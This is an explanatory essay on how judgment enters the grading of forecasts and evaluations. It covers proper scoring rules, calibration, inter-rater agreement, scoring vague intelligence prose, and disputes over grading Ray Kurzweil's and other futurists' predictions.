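# Scoring forecasts and evaluations when the criteria leave room for judgment

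## Where judgment enters when a prediction is checked

Forecast verification means comparing predictions with what later happened and grading the forecaster on the result. Meteorologists had argued over it for more than half a century when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, attributed much of the trouble to the lack of an agreed scale of goodness. Verification has since spread from the weather to elections, wars and new technologies. Tests of AI systems raise a similar problem, because somebody has to decide whether the system passed. A rain gauge leaves little room for disagreement about whether a rain forecast was right, but two careful people can give different grades to a prediction that a negotiation will fail.

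A criterion is the stated condition for counting a prediction as true or a system as having passed. Discretion is the room a criterion leaves for two competent, honest people to reach different verdicts on the same facts. The judge is the person, panel, vote or program that applies the criterion. Resolution is when the judge declares a forecast question true, false or void.

A forecast's resolution can differ from the ground truth, which is what actually happened. Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The launch took place, but the contract's rules named the US Department of Defense as the source of confirmation. The Department would not comment, so the exchange resolved the contract as false.

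### From statement to score

Suppose a columnist writes in February that "the talks will probably fail this year". Turning that sentence into a grade takes four decisions.

Suppose a columnist writes in February that talks will "probably fail this year". Someone has to decide what the columnist claimed. "Fail" could mean that one side walks out, or only that nobody signs anything. "This year" could end on 31 December or the following February. "Probably" could mean 55% or 90%.

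Someone then has to decide whether the prediction came true. Suppose the prediction was that talks would fail, and the delegations adjourn in November, set no date for resuming, and sign a partial accord in January. The prediction was right if the criterion is "no signed agreement by 31 December", but wrong if it is "one side formally withdraws". People who agree on every fact about the talks can therefore reach different verdicts.

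Whoever compiles the record must also decide which predictions count. In April the same columnist called a deal "within reach". The compiler may enter both statements, only the later one, or only the one that sounded like a forecast. The last step is scoring, which may be a plain hit or miss, partial credit for a near thing, or a grade that depends on what probability "probably" is taken to mean. Even two defensible options at each step give sixteen ways to get from one sentence to a grade, though many of them produce the same grade.

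Graders reached very different results when they checked the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, had volunteers grade 172 of them on a five-point scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. Nine volunteers he recruited himself chose "true" or "weakly true" in 42% of their verdicts, and a second group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, did so in 30%. Kurzweil himself had judged 102 of 108 predictions correct (94%) in one count and 127 of 147 (86%) in another.

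Some of the gap between the two volunteer groups may come from the mix of items, since most of the nine graded only part of the list. The gap between the volunteers and Kurzweil is too wide for that explanation, but it doesn't show whose grades were right. As one commenter on the post pointed out, graders may not know how widespread a new technology already is, and Kurzweil may overestimate it.

The totals of 108, 147 and 172 differ because the counters used their own judgment about where to split Kurzweil's text into predictions. He wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One grader marked the first half false and the second half true, which gives the passage a score of 50% if it counts as two predictions and 0% if it counts as one. The instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil* also extended the deadline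 to 2011, because Armstrong thought that Kurzweil had forced many predictions into a ten-year format that did not suit them. The extension was reasonable, but a stricter judge could just as reasonably have refused it.

### Vagueness, subjectivity and criteria that move

Discretion has several sources, and they call for different remedies.

Vagueness is unclear wording. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product for under 100 dollars. Gil reports that as the date approached, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling regularly. One candidate was a company's test kitchen, which at first gave its food away. An arbiter eventually ruled but was still unsure that the ruling was correct. More facts about the kitchen would hardly have helped, because it was unclear what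 "restaurant" meant in the bet.

A criterion is subjective when applying it takes a judgment that no measurement can replace. The forecast "The smaller country will get a bad deal" is easy to understand, but someone has to weigh the concessions to decide whether it came true. A subjective criterion can still come with a definite procedure. If three named historians will vote on 1 March, it is clear how the verdict will be reached, even though the verdict itself is uncertain.

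Flexibility after the fact means that the criterion can still change once the result is known. Even a precisely worded prediction can allow this. If a forecaster says that inflation will fall by half a point but names no price index, he can wait for the figures and pick an index that shows that fall. Preregistration, a dated public record of predictions and criteria made before the results, prevents such changes, but it does not make a vague word in the record any more precise.

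The three often occur together. For a later round of grading, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told volunteers to use their "intuitive assessment" of Kurzweil's words wherever these were ambiguous. Where the wording was vague, this instruction left its meaning to each grader's judgment, and the graders already knew how 2019 had turned out.

Tighter wording has its own drawback. The missile contract was quite unambiguous, but it failed because its literal terms didn't match what traders wanted to know. Gil therefore thinks that where a precise criterion is likely to miss the point, a looser one applied by a trusted arbiter may work better. Disputed market resolutions show that this approach breaks down when people stop trusting the arbiter.

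### Two scores for a probability

Suppose now that the columnist replaces "probably" with 70%, and that everyone accepts "no signed agreement by 31 December" as the criterion. Write *p* for the stated probability and *y* for the outcome, coded 1 if the talks fail and 0 if they don't. The Brier score is the squared difference:

$$(p-y)^2$$

The columnist's 70% forecast that the talks will fail gets a Brier score of 0.09 if they fail and 0.49 if they succeed. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so the same forecast scores 0.36 if the talks fail (−ln 0.7) and 1.20 if they succeed (−ln 0.3). Lower is better on both. According to Waghmare and Ziegel's *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, a similar site, uses the logarithmic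 score.

Both scores are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability she believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that such scores encourage forecasters to be careful and honest. Brier worried in 1950 that forecasters would instead focus on the scoring formula rather than the weather, which he called "hedging" or "playing the system".

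For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If a forecaster believes *q* and reports *p*, her expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2 = q(1-q)+(q-p)^2$$

as follows from the decomposition in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014). Her report affects only the last term, and that term is zero exactly when *p* equals *q*. For the logarithmic score the expected value is −*q* ln *p* − (1−*q*) ln(1−*p*). Its slope in *p* is −*q*/*p* + (1−*q*)/(1−*p*), which is zero only at *p* = *q*, and the curve rises on either side. The table works this out for someone who believes that the talks have a 70% chance of failing.

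| Reported chance of failure | Brier if they fail | Brier if they succeed | Expected Brier | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | infinite |

Plausible alternatives lack this property. If the penalty is the plain distance between *p* and *y*, without squaring, a forecaster who believes 70% has an expected penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, and so does best by feigning certainty. Counting hits, where any forecast above 50% counts as a "yes", is proper but not strictly proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that it cannot distinguish between forecasts on the same side of the threshold, so forecasts of 51% and 99% score the same.

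Small adjustments can also break propriety. Because the logarithmic score has no upper limit, scorers sometimes put a floor under the probability. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, proves that a floor of 0.1% makes the score improper. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 0.05% chance. If it happens, the floor gives her the same penalty whether she reported 0.05% or zero, and if it doesn't happen, zero scores slightly better. She therefore gets a better expected score by reporting zero. The distortion is tiny here and affects only extreme forecasts, but the scorer still has to choose the floor.

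The choice between two proper scores matters more, because someone who makes it after seeing the outcomes can choose the winner. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose one forecaster gives 99% to each of ten events, another gives 75%, and nine of the ten happen. Lower scores are better, so the first forecaster wins on the Brier score, 0.098 to 0.113. The second wins on the logarithmic score, 0.40 to 0.47, because it penalizes a single miss at 99% so heavily.

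Even the name "Brier score" is ambiguous. Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for all categories, both rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, while the modern version above runs from 0 to 1. His ten sample forecasts of rain scored 0.19 on the original scale, which is 0.095 on the modern one.

The scoring formulas take a single outcome, *y*, as given and don't allow for two judges who disagree about it. If one judge calls the November adjournment a failure and the other doesn't, a 70% forecast of failure scores 0.09 under the first verdict and 0.49 under the second, and no property of the scoring rule can decide between them. A proper scoring rule also encourages forecasters to report their probability of the judge's verdict, even when it differs from their probability of the event. A forecaster who believes that the talks have a 70% chance of failing, but only a 50% chance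 of being judged a failure, does best to report 50%. Gil lists predicting the arbiter's decision instead of the event among the problems caused by ambiguity.

### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a forecaster gives twenty events a 70% chance and fourteen of them happen, she is perfectly calibrated at that level.

A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. In Brier's ten cases it rained three times, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated without distinguishing rainy days from dry ones. That constant forecast scores 0.42 on Brier's scale, worse than the 0.19 for the actual forecasts. Brier concluded that forecasts near 0 or 100% are generally the most useful, provided that the observed frequencies match them.

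A forecaster's measured calibration depends on how the judge resolves arguable cases. Suppose that of twenty forecasts at 70%, eleven clearly came true, five clearly did not, and four are arguable. A strict judge finds a frequency of 55% and calls the forecaster overconfident. A lenient judge finds 75% and calls her slightly underconfident. The two judgments would lead to different advice for her.

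### How far judges agree

Giving the same items to several independent judges can show how much discretion a criterion leaves. Inter-rater agreement is how often they reach the same verdict. In *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025) work through a hypothetical case in which obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. The arithmetic would be the same for 20 predictions that judges call true or false.

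| | C: abnormal | C: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: abnormal** | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| **A: normal** | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| **Total** | 9 | 11 | 20 |

Obstetricians A and C agree on 17 of the 20 traces, or 85%. Some of that would occur even if neither looked at the traces. A says "abnormal" 30% of the time and C 45%, so two people answering at random at those rates would agree in 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 52% of cases. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the judges actually fill:

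$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.85-0.52}{1-0.52}\approx 0.69$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The correction matters most when nearly all verdicts go the same way. Suppose two judges call the same 17 of 20 predictions true. Of the other three, the first judge calls two true and the second calls only the third true. They again agree 85% of the time, but chance alone would produce 86% agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero. Their verdicts give no evidence that they can pick out the same false predictions.

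One unusual judge can also lower the measured agreement. When Vanbelle and colleagues include all five obstetricians in the example, average pairwise agreement is 73% and kappa is 0.45. Without obstetrician E, who called 12 traces abnormal while the others called between 6 and 9, the figures rise to 88% and 0.75. Small samples make all such figures imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for A and C's kappa runs from 0.38 to 1.00, and five judges would need about 121 cases to estimate an agreement of around 80% to within five percentage points either way.

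High agreement shows that a criterion leaves little discretion to the judges who took part, but they can still all reach the wrong verdict if they share a mistaken belief about the facts.

### What recounted misses cost

Discretion does the most damage when it consistently favours one result. Suppose a forecasting method claims ten correct yes-or-no predictions out of ten. A method without skill is right half the time, so its chance of getting all ten right is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. For a method that is right 90% of the time, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The likelihood ratio in favour of skill is therefore about 357, meaning that the skilled method is about 357 times more likely to produce this record than the unskilled one.

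The logarithmic score contains the same information. As *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains, if the events are independent, the sum of a forecaster's log scores is the logarithm of the probability she gave to everything that happened. Ten correct predictions at 90% give a total penalty of 1.05, and ten at 50% give 6.93. The difference, 5.88, is the natural logarithm of 357.

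Now suppose the criterion is loose enough that a friendly judge counts half of all misses as hits. The judge doesn't have to lie, because the talks did adjourn and an adjournment is a kind of failure. The method without skill now scores a hit with probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and ten hits in a row have probability 0.75¹⁰, about 5.6%. Half of the good method's misses also become hits, so its hit rate rises from 0.90 to 0.95. The likelihood ratio falls to (0.95/0.75)¹⁰, or about 11.

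| Share of misses recounted as hits | Ten out of ten without skill | Ten out of ten with 90% skill | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 35% | 357 |
| One in ten | 0.25% | 39% | 154 |
| One in four | 0.9% | 46% | 50 |
| Half | 5.6% | 60% | 11 |
| Three in four | 26% | 78% | 3 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Recounting even one miss in ten as a hit cuts the likelihood ratio by more than half. The effect on a reader's conclusion depends on their initial odds. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 100 that the method has skill would end at a probability of about 78% with the strict count, but about 10% if judges could recount half the misses as hits.

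The calculation assumes that the ten predictions are independent, and real ones often are not. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* observed that one could make a thousand predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes, and nearly all of them would be right or wrong together. If all ten predictions depend on a single event, ten hits are only as much evidence as one, and the likelihood ratio is 1.8 even under a strict count. If the predictions are independent, a longer record can make up for a loose criterion. When judges can recount half the misses as hits, 25 straight hits provide as much evidence as ten under a strict count.

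## Scoring predictions written in vague language

An editor could ask the columnist to replace "probably" with 70%, but forecasts already in print can't be changed, and most published forecasts about politics use words like "probably". In 2006 the intelligence company Stratfor wrote that a hardline Iranian cleric had a "fair chance" of entering the Assembly of Experts, and that the nuclear crisis would "likely" end with Tehran "backing down". *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) uses these two forecasts to show why such language is hard to score. A "fair chance" could mean 20%, 50% or 80%. It is also unclear what would count as "backing down", because after a negotiated settlement each side can claim that the other gave way.

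Readers interpret words like "likely" very differently. In a 1983 study by Ruth Beyth-Marom, which Lehner and colleagues cite, people took "likely" to mean anything from 30% to 80%. If the event happens, a forecast of "likely" gets a Brier score of 0.49 when read as 30% and 0.04 when read as 80%. If it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.09 and 0.64.

Because a word like "likely" can cover a range of probabilities, forecasters who grade their own predictions can give themselves better scores than they earned. Suppose a forecaster calls twenty events "likely" and ten of them happen. If he recalls having meant 80% for the ten that happened and 30% for the ten that didn't, his average Brier score is 0.065, against 0.25 for someone who said 50% every time. He may believe his own recollection, since Lehner and colleagues expect hindsight to distort memory in this way.

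Forecasters have argued, sometimes vigorously, that vague wording is worth keeping. For example, "backing down" conveys in two words that a government will accept something worse than what it said it wanted, and a tighter criterion would lose that meaning. Many forecasters also think that numbers would suggest more precision than their forecasts have. These are reasonable defences of vague writing, but such writing leaves readers with no way to tell a good forecaster from a bad one.

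Earlier research mostly avoided the problem. Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a long-running study of political forecasters, had experts give numerical forecasts on carefully defined questions but did not examine the forecasts they published in the ordinary way.

### Inferring a probability from prose

Lehner and colleagues keep the vague wording and divide the work of interpreting it among people who can't see each other's answers. First, someone uses a fixed protocol to list every unconditional forecast in the document. The list stays close to the original wording, even where that wording is very vague, because dropping the vague forecasts would mean grading only part of the document.

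Several readers then get the list and the document. For each event, they write down the probability the text conveys, regardless of their own beliefs. They may decline to answer, and the scorer averages the answers they give.

A separate group of raters decides what happened. They see a past-tense description of each event and its time period, but not the document or the readers' probabilities. This is called blind grading because the raters don't know what the forecaster predicted. Each rater works alone and chooses "true", "false", "I don't know", or one of two intermediate answers, leaning true or leaning false. The scorer treats a leaning as a full verdict, and one verdict settles the event if no other rater contradicts it. The forecasts can then be scored like any others.

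The table shows five events from a 2007 US National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq. The error is the absolute difference between the average probability and the outcome.

| Event, January 2007 to mid-2009 | Readers | Average | Raters | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab groups in Kirkuk violently resist Kurdish encroachment | 90%, 90%, 85% | 88% | true, don't know | 0.12 |
| Outside actors are not a major driver of violence | 80%, 85%, no answer | 83% | false, don't know | 0.83 |
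| Outside actors are not a major driver of stability | 80%, 85%, no answer | 83% | true, don't know | 0.17 |
| Syria gives Iraqi Baathists a safe haven | 90%, 95%, 70% | 85% | true, true | 0.15 |
| Turkey eliminates a Kurdish group's safe haven in northern Iraq | 70%, 30%, 50% | 50% | true, false | not scored |

The second and third rows come from a single sentence in the estimate, and the readers gave both forecasts the same probability. One error is five times the other because a single rater thought that outside actors had been a major driver of violence but not of stability. The estimate also called Turkey "determined" to eliminate the safe haven, which one reader took as a 70% forecast of success and another as 30%, and the raters disagreed about whether Turkey had succeeded.

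The blinding isn't perfect, because the second and third statements kept the document's "not" and a rater could use it to guess which way the forecast had gone. Most such documents describe what their authors expect, so the guess would usually be right.

### Fourteen documents and 237 events

Lehner and colleagues tried the method on nine Stratfor forecasts, three from the defence publisher Jane's and two National Intelligence Estimates. The readers were six staff members of MITRE, a research organisation, most with years of experience in intelligence or policy. Three read all fourteen documents.

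For all but one of the 237 events, most readers were willing to name a probability from the prose. On the 201 events where the three main readers all did so, their intraclass correlation was 0.70, which means that roughly 70% of the variation in their numbers came from differences between events rather than between readers. With six readers on the two intelligence estimates, the correlation was 0.62.

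Some readers also gave higher probabilities than others, with one averaging 71% across the events and another 62%. About 61% of the scorable events came true, so the same documents would look about ten points overconfident by the first reader's estimates and about right by the second's. Averaging several readers' estimates reduces the effect of these differences, but it also pulls extreme estimates toward the middle, which can make a document look more cautious than any one reader found it.

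When two raters both gave a verdict on an event, they agreed 79% of the time. If each rater judged events true at about the same rate as in the final verdicts, they would agree 53% of the time by chance, so kappa would be about 0.56. The final verdicts were true for 115 events and false for 72. The other 50, about a fifth of the total, never got a usable verdict and were not scored.

The forecasts then scored poorly on one measure of accuracy and well on another. The mean absolute error was 0.356, which Lehner and colleagues call quite high, given that saying 50% every time guarantees 0.50. Events that happened had received an average probability of 74%, and events that didn't had received 52%. But calibration was good, with observed frequencies differing from the inferred probabilities by 11 percentage points on average. For example, 41 of the 51 events at the 90% level happened.

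The error score looks bad partly because of what authors choose to write about. They have little space and leave out the obvious, so few forecasts are close to 0 or 100%. They also tend to describe what they expect to happen and seldom mention what they think won't. As a result, 61% of the scored forecasts fell between 70% and 90%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who publishes only her 75% forecasts will have an error of 0.25 three times out of four and 0.75 the fourth time. Her average error is 0.375, slightly worse than the documents' average. Lehner and colleagues could think of no way these habits would artificially produce good calibration, so they trust the calibration result and largely disregard the error score.

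Another reason to disregard it is that absolute error is not a proper score, as they acknowledge. The forecaster in the example could cut her error to 0.25 by claiming 100% every time. Someone who called all 187 scored events certain would have been wrong 72 times, for an error of 0.385. The analysts, who expressed varying degrees of doubt, had an error only 0.03 lower.

Good calibration is a modest achievement, though, as the constant 30% forecast of rain showed. Lehner and colleagues compare their figures with a 2009 study by Mandel, Barnes and Hannigan, in which intelligence analysts gave 580 numerical forecasts about roughly the same regions. On the mean squared gap between probability and frequency, where lower is better, the vague documents scored 0.018, the numerical forecasts 0.014 and Tetlock's experts 0.025. On a measure of how well the forecasts separated events that happened from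 events that didn't, the documents scored 0.24 and the numerical forecasts 0.58. Some of the difference on this second measure must come from the documents' narrow range of probabilities, but it's impossible to tell how much because the two studies used different questions.

Hindsight could have biased these results. For eleven of the documents, the readers inferred probabilities years after the events, when they may well have known the outcomes. A reader who knows that something happened may find the forecast of it more confident than it was, which would make the document look more accurate. To check for this, the team had readers assess three Stratfor forecasts for 2011 in March of that year, then waited for the outcomes.

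| Stratfor documents | Forecasts | Gap between average probabilities of events that did and didn't happen | Mean absolute error | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read after the events | 59 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Read in advance | 52 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

Hindsight should have made the first row look better than the second, but it looks worse. That is reassuring, though the rows compare different documents from different years. The 2011 forecast for Sudan greatly improved the second row, because fourteen of its sixteen scored events didn't happen and readers had given those fourteen an average probability of 7.5%. A cleaner test would give the same document to two groups of readers, one of which knows nothing about the subject. Lehner and colleagues recommend including uninformed readers. They also found that correcting for raters' mistakes, which they estimated from the rate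 of agreement, barely changed the calibration curve.

The method works best for checking whether a publisher's words mean what readers take them to mean. It is weaker for comparing two publishers, because each chooses its own events. For such comparisons, Lehner and colleagues suggest having readers infer probabilities from both sources for one common list of well-defined events. This would remove the effect of that choice and most of the difficulty in judging outcomes, but only for events that both sources discuss.

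### Ray Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil seldom expresses doubt about his predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, so graders have no probabilities to infer. They use judgment only in deciding what he claimed and whether it happened. Several people have graded the predictions, so their grades can be compared to see why they differ.

For the 2009 predictions, Armstrong sent each volunteer the 172 statements in a different random order. According to *Assessing Kurzweil*, nine of the eighteen volunteers returned verdicts, 531 in total. One graded all 172 statements and another graded only ten. The Youtopia group could choose which statements to grade. They graded all but one, and most of those received a single verdict.

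Armstrong told graders to give ambiguous predictions no benefit of the doubt. If a prediction said people would "routinely" do something, graders were to ask how a reader in 1999 would have pictured that world. A prediction counted only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it. Graders were not to mark predictions down for being trivial, so "Computers will get faster" would be true.

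In a second round, Armstrong split Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers gave 3,078 verdicts on the same five-point scale.

| Grading | Statements | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine volunteers, for 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia, for 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers, for 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |
| Kurzweil himself, for 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |

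The last row comes from Kurzweil's *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). He calls 115 predictions entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The table leaves out the 17 partially correct predictions and the volunteers' "cannot decide" verdicts.

The volunteers who judged the predictions for 2019 agreed with each other moderately well. On a scale where 1 is "true" and 5 is "false", the standard deviation of their verdicts on a statement averaged 0.97. It would have been 1.4 if the verdicts had been spread evenly over the scale, and 2 if half had been "true" and half "false". The volunteers were unanimous on five statements, mostly about virtual reality, and called all five false. They disagreed most about the claim that computing is so widespread that a student not having a computer "is rarely an issue".

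Differences in the items graded can't explain much of the twelve-point gap between the two volunteer groups for 2009. Youtopia covered nearly the whole list, and the nine volunteers worked through it in random order, so on average both groups graded much the same mix. Their instructions differed slightly. Youtopia's graders weren't told to judge each statement separately from its neighbours, so a false statement may have lowered the grade of the one next to it. One group may also have been stricter than the other.

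The gap between the volunteers and Kurzweil is much larger, and splitting predictions accounts for some of it. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he counted 108 predictions in January 2010. By October he counted 147, and his score had fallen from 94% to 86%, though he was still grading himself. The number he called only partially correct rose from 3 to 17.

But splitting can't account for the rest. Even if Armstrong's list only divided Kurzweil's 147 predictions more finely, and all 25 extra statements were false, the 127 that Kurzweil considers correct would still make up 74% of the 172. Lateness also explains little. The "essentially correct" predictions, which Kurzweil expected to come true within a year or two, make up only eight percentage points of his score, and Armstrong had already given him two extra years.

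Most of the gap must therefore come from how the graders read the words and what they believed about the world. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marks this correct because people carry phones in their pockets and clip music players to their sleeves, and he cites a jacket with eighteen pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He marks this "essentially correct" because he counts nearly a dozen, including the printer on the desk, and says that a processor with several cores is several computers.

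Kurzweil interprets the nouns in his predictions broadly and sets a low bar for the quantities. He counts any device with a processor that serves one person as a "personal computer", and he takes "common" to mean much less than "usual". One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested that he calls a thing common once anyone can buy it. Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common, and he defended the prediction by saying that many chips already used vertical stacking. IEEE Spectrum cites a market survey's forecast that such chips would make up about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest of the chip market by 2015.

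Kurzweil answers some of this criticism fairly. He wrote in the 1990s and shouldn't be held to what shops meant by "personal computer" in 2010. He also objects that critics pick out his worst predictions. One critic listed three correct predictions and five false ones and left out nearly all the others. But Kurzweil complains of "myopic" readings while defending other predictions by their exact wording. For example, he notes that he said only that eyeglass displays would exist, not that they would be common. John Rennie, who wrote the *IEEE Spectrum* critique, finds these positions hard to reconcile. A grader can reasonably read predictions for their gist or read them literally, but a grader who picks whichever reading favors each prediction will mark nearly all of them correct.

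Kurzweil's leniency favours him, so it could reflect self-interest, but he may also sincerely believe that the technologies are more widespread than other people think. Either explanation would produce the same grades. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* proposed showing the volunteers Kurzweil's arguments for each item and seeing how many change their verdicts. This would separate volunteers who had lacked facts, and change their verdicts because of his evidence, from those who accept the evidence but keep their verdicts because they interpret the prediction's wording differently.

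### Near misses and what to count

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Spicer explains in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* that the aim was to learn whether such people could predict accurately fifty years ahead, because if they could, forecasts about advanced AI would deserve more weight. Karnofsky chose writers famous for their stories because people famous for good predictions would have been a biased sample. Arb used only their non-fiction and collected about a third of it.

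Arb gave a prediction two points if it was "unambiguously right", one if it was an "ambiguous or near miss" and none if it was "unambiguously wrong". Karnofsky judged that about half of Asimov's and Clarke's predictions were right, and closer to 35% of Heinlein's. He also had the predictions rated for difficulty and found Asimov's correct predictions the most impressive. Overall, he thought the three had done fine.

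Dan Luu, a programmer whose analysis Spicer recommends as a counterweight, thought Karnofsky's scoring too generous. Karnofsky had left the middle category out of his percentages, but Luu counts near misses as misses. Luu would also have thrown out some of the hits, because he doesn't consider a claim that something "may well" happen to be a prediction, since no outcome could prove it wrong.

How the scorer treats predictions that fall between right and wrong can change the score a great deal. Suppose a writer makes twenty predictions, of which eight are right, six wrong and six near misses. He scores 57% if the scorer drops the near misses, 55% if they earn half credit and 40% if they count as wrong. The verdicts are the same in all three cases, so the seventeen-point range comes only from how the scorer counts the near misses.

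Luu took Kurzweil's predictions from a list on Wikipedia, required each to be true as written, and accepted 4 of 59, or 7%. Counting as correct three that he considered too doubtful to rate would make it 7 of 62. No futurist whose predictions he could score did better than 10%. The 7% isn't directly comparable with the volunteers' 42%, because the Wikipedia list covers several books and decades. Someone would have to apply Luu's standard to Armstrong's 172 statements to know how much of the difference comes from strictness.

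Luu graded one set of predictions by two standards, and the results show how much strictness can affect a score. Steve Yegge, a software engineer, made nine gradable predictions about his industry in 2004. Luu gives him 4.5 out of 9 (50%) on a literal reading, but between 7 and 8 (78% to 89%) if being right about the direction is enough. Yegge graded himself lower than Luu had, so people don't always grade themselves generously.

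A similar dispute arose over Armstrong's results for 2019. He pooled all the verdicts and found that 12% were "true". Luu instead averaged the verdicts on each statement and rounded to the nearest grade, which made only 3 of the 105 statements "true". Luu considers the pooled figure meaningless, partly because volunteers skipped statements. But 24 of the 34 volunteers graded every statement, and Armstrong reports that leaving out the four who had skipped around made no visible difference.

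Averaging is also biased against both extreme categories. A statement can average close to 1 only if almost everyone calls it true, because nobody can grade it better than 1 to offset a dissenter. The same thing happens at the other end, where Luu's method rates 32 statements, or 30%, as "false", although 50% of the pooled verdicts were "false". The drop from 12% to 3% is therefore not evidence that Kurzweil did worse than Armstrong thought, since 12% is the share of verdicts that were "true" and 3% is the share of statements that nearly all the graders called true.

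These percentages mean little without some idea of how hard the predictions were. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, because the predictions weren't simple yes-or-no questions. When readers asked what the chance rate was, he admitted that there was no good way to establish one for such varied and ambiguous statements. Luu argues that Kurzweil's few correct predictions were mostly safe ones, such as wide use of cochlear implants by 2019, and that wrong predictions shouldn't earn credit for being bold.

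It is hard to judge afterwards how difficult a prediction was, because whatever happened tends to look obvious. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* proposed asking non-experts in advance which of a futurist's predictions they agree with, then comparing their record with the futurist's. Another reader reported having done something similar in high school, marking agreement and disagreement in the margins of Kurzweil's book. The futurist still gets no credit in such a comparison for thinking of the prediction, which several commenters considered the harder part.

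### Almost right, or right but late

Forecasters often ask for partial credit when their predictions miss. Kurzweil argues for it using his $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test by holding a conversation like a human's. If a computer first passes in 2033, Kurzweil accepts that Kapor would win the money, but says that his own vision of the future would still have been the correct one, because his critics think he is wrong by centuries.

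"It will happen" and "it will happen by 2029" are separate claims, and a scorer can reasonably grade them separately. But Kurzweil explains in the same essay that he began studying technological trends because most inventions fail through bad timing. A prediction that comes true ten years late is of little use to a business that planned around it. IEEE Spectrum points out that a business that acted on his dates for self-driving cars or real-time translation could have been in trouble.

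Extra time also helps forecasters who know nothing. A technology with a 10% chance of arriving in any given year has a 65% chance of arriving within ten years, 72% within twelve and 88% within twenty. Allowing two years' grace on ten-year predictions should therefore add about seven hits per hundred from luck alone, and allowing ten years should add about 23.

A judge can give credit for an "almost right" forecast by letting the outcome *y* in the Brier score take a value between 0 and 1. Suppose one forecaster said 90% that the talks would fail and another said 60%, and the talks succeed by a single vote. The usual scores, with *y* at 0, are 0.81 and 0.36. If the judge decides that the talks came 40% of the way to failing and sets *y* at 0.4, the scores become 0.25 and 0.04. Both scores improve, but the overconfident forecaster's improves more, and the gap shrinks from 0.45 to 0.21.

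The adjustment is fair only if it also applies to narrow hits. If the talks had failed by one vote, the same judge should set *y* at 0.6. The bold forecaster's score would then worsen from 0.01 to 0.09, and the cautious one's would improve from 0.16 to 0. Forecasters have reason to point out their near misses but not their narrow hits, so a judge who relies on them to raise close cases will mostly hear about the misses.

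Tetlock's research, as Lehner and colleagues summarise it, covers more than ten thousand predictions about 57 countries over fourteen years. Experts whose forecasts had failed told him that they had almost been right or were just off on timing. In *Expert Political Judgment*, he recalculated their scores with allowances for such defences. The allowances most helped the weaker forecasters, who tended to explain everything by one big idea and to express more confidence. This narrowed the gap between them and the better forecasters but generally did not close it. Recalculating the scores is better than dismissing the defences, because it shows how much allowance a forecaster needs before their record looks good.

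### Language models as graders

Grading a track record by hand is slow. Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting the texts. Spicer, who works at the forecasting organisation Sage, tested whether language models could do the other two steps, finding and scoring the predictions. He gave GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models from 2024, a newspaper article by Asimov and compared their results with Arb's.

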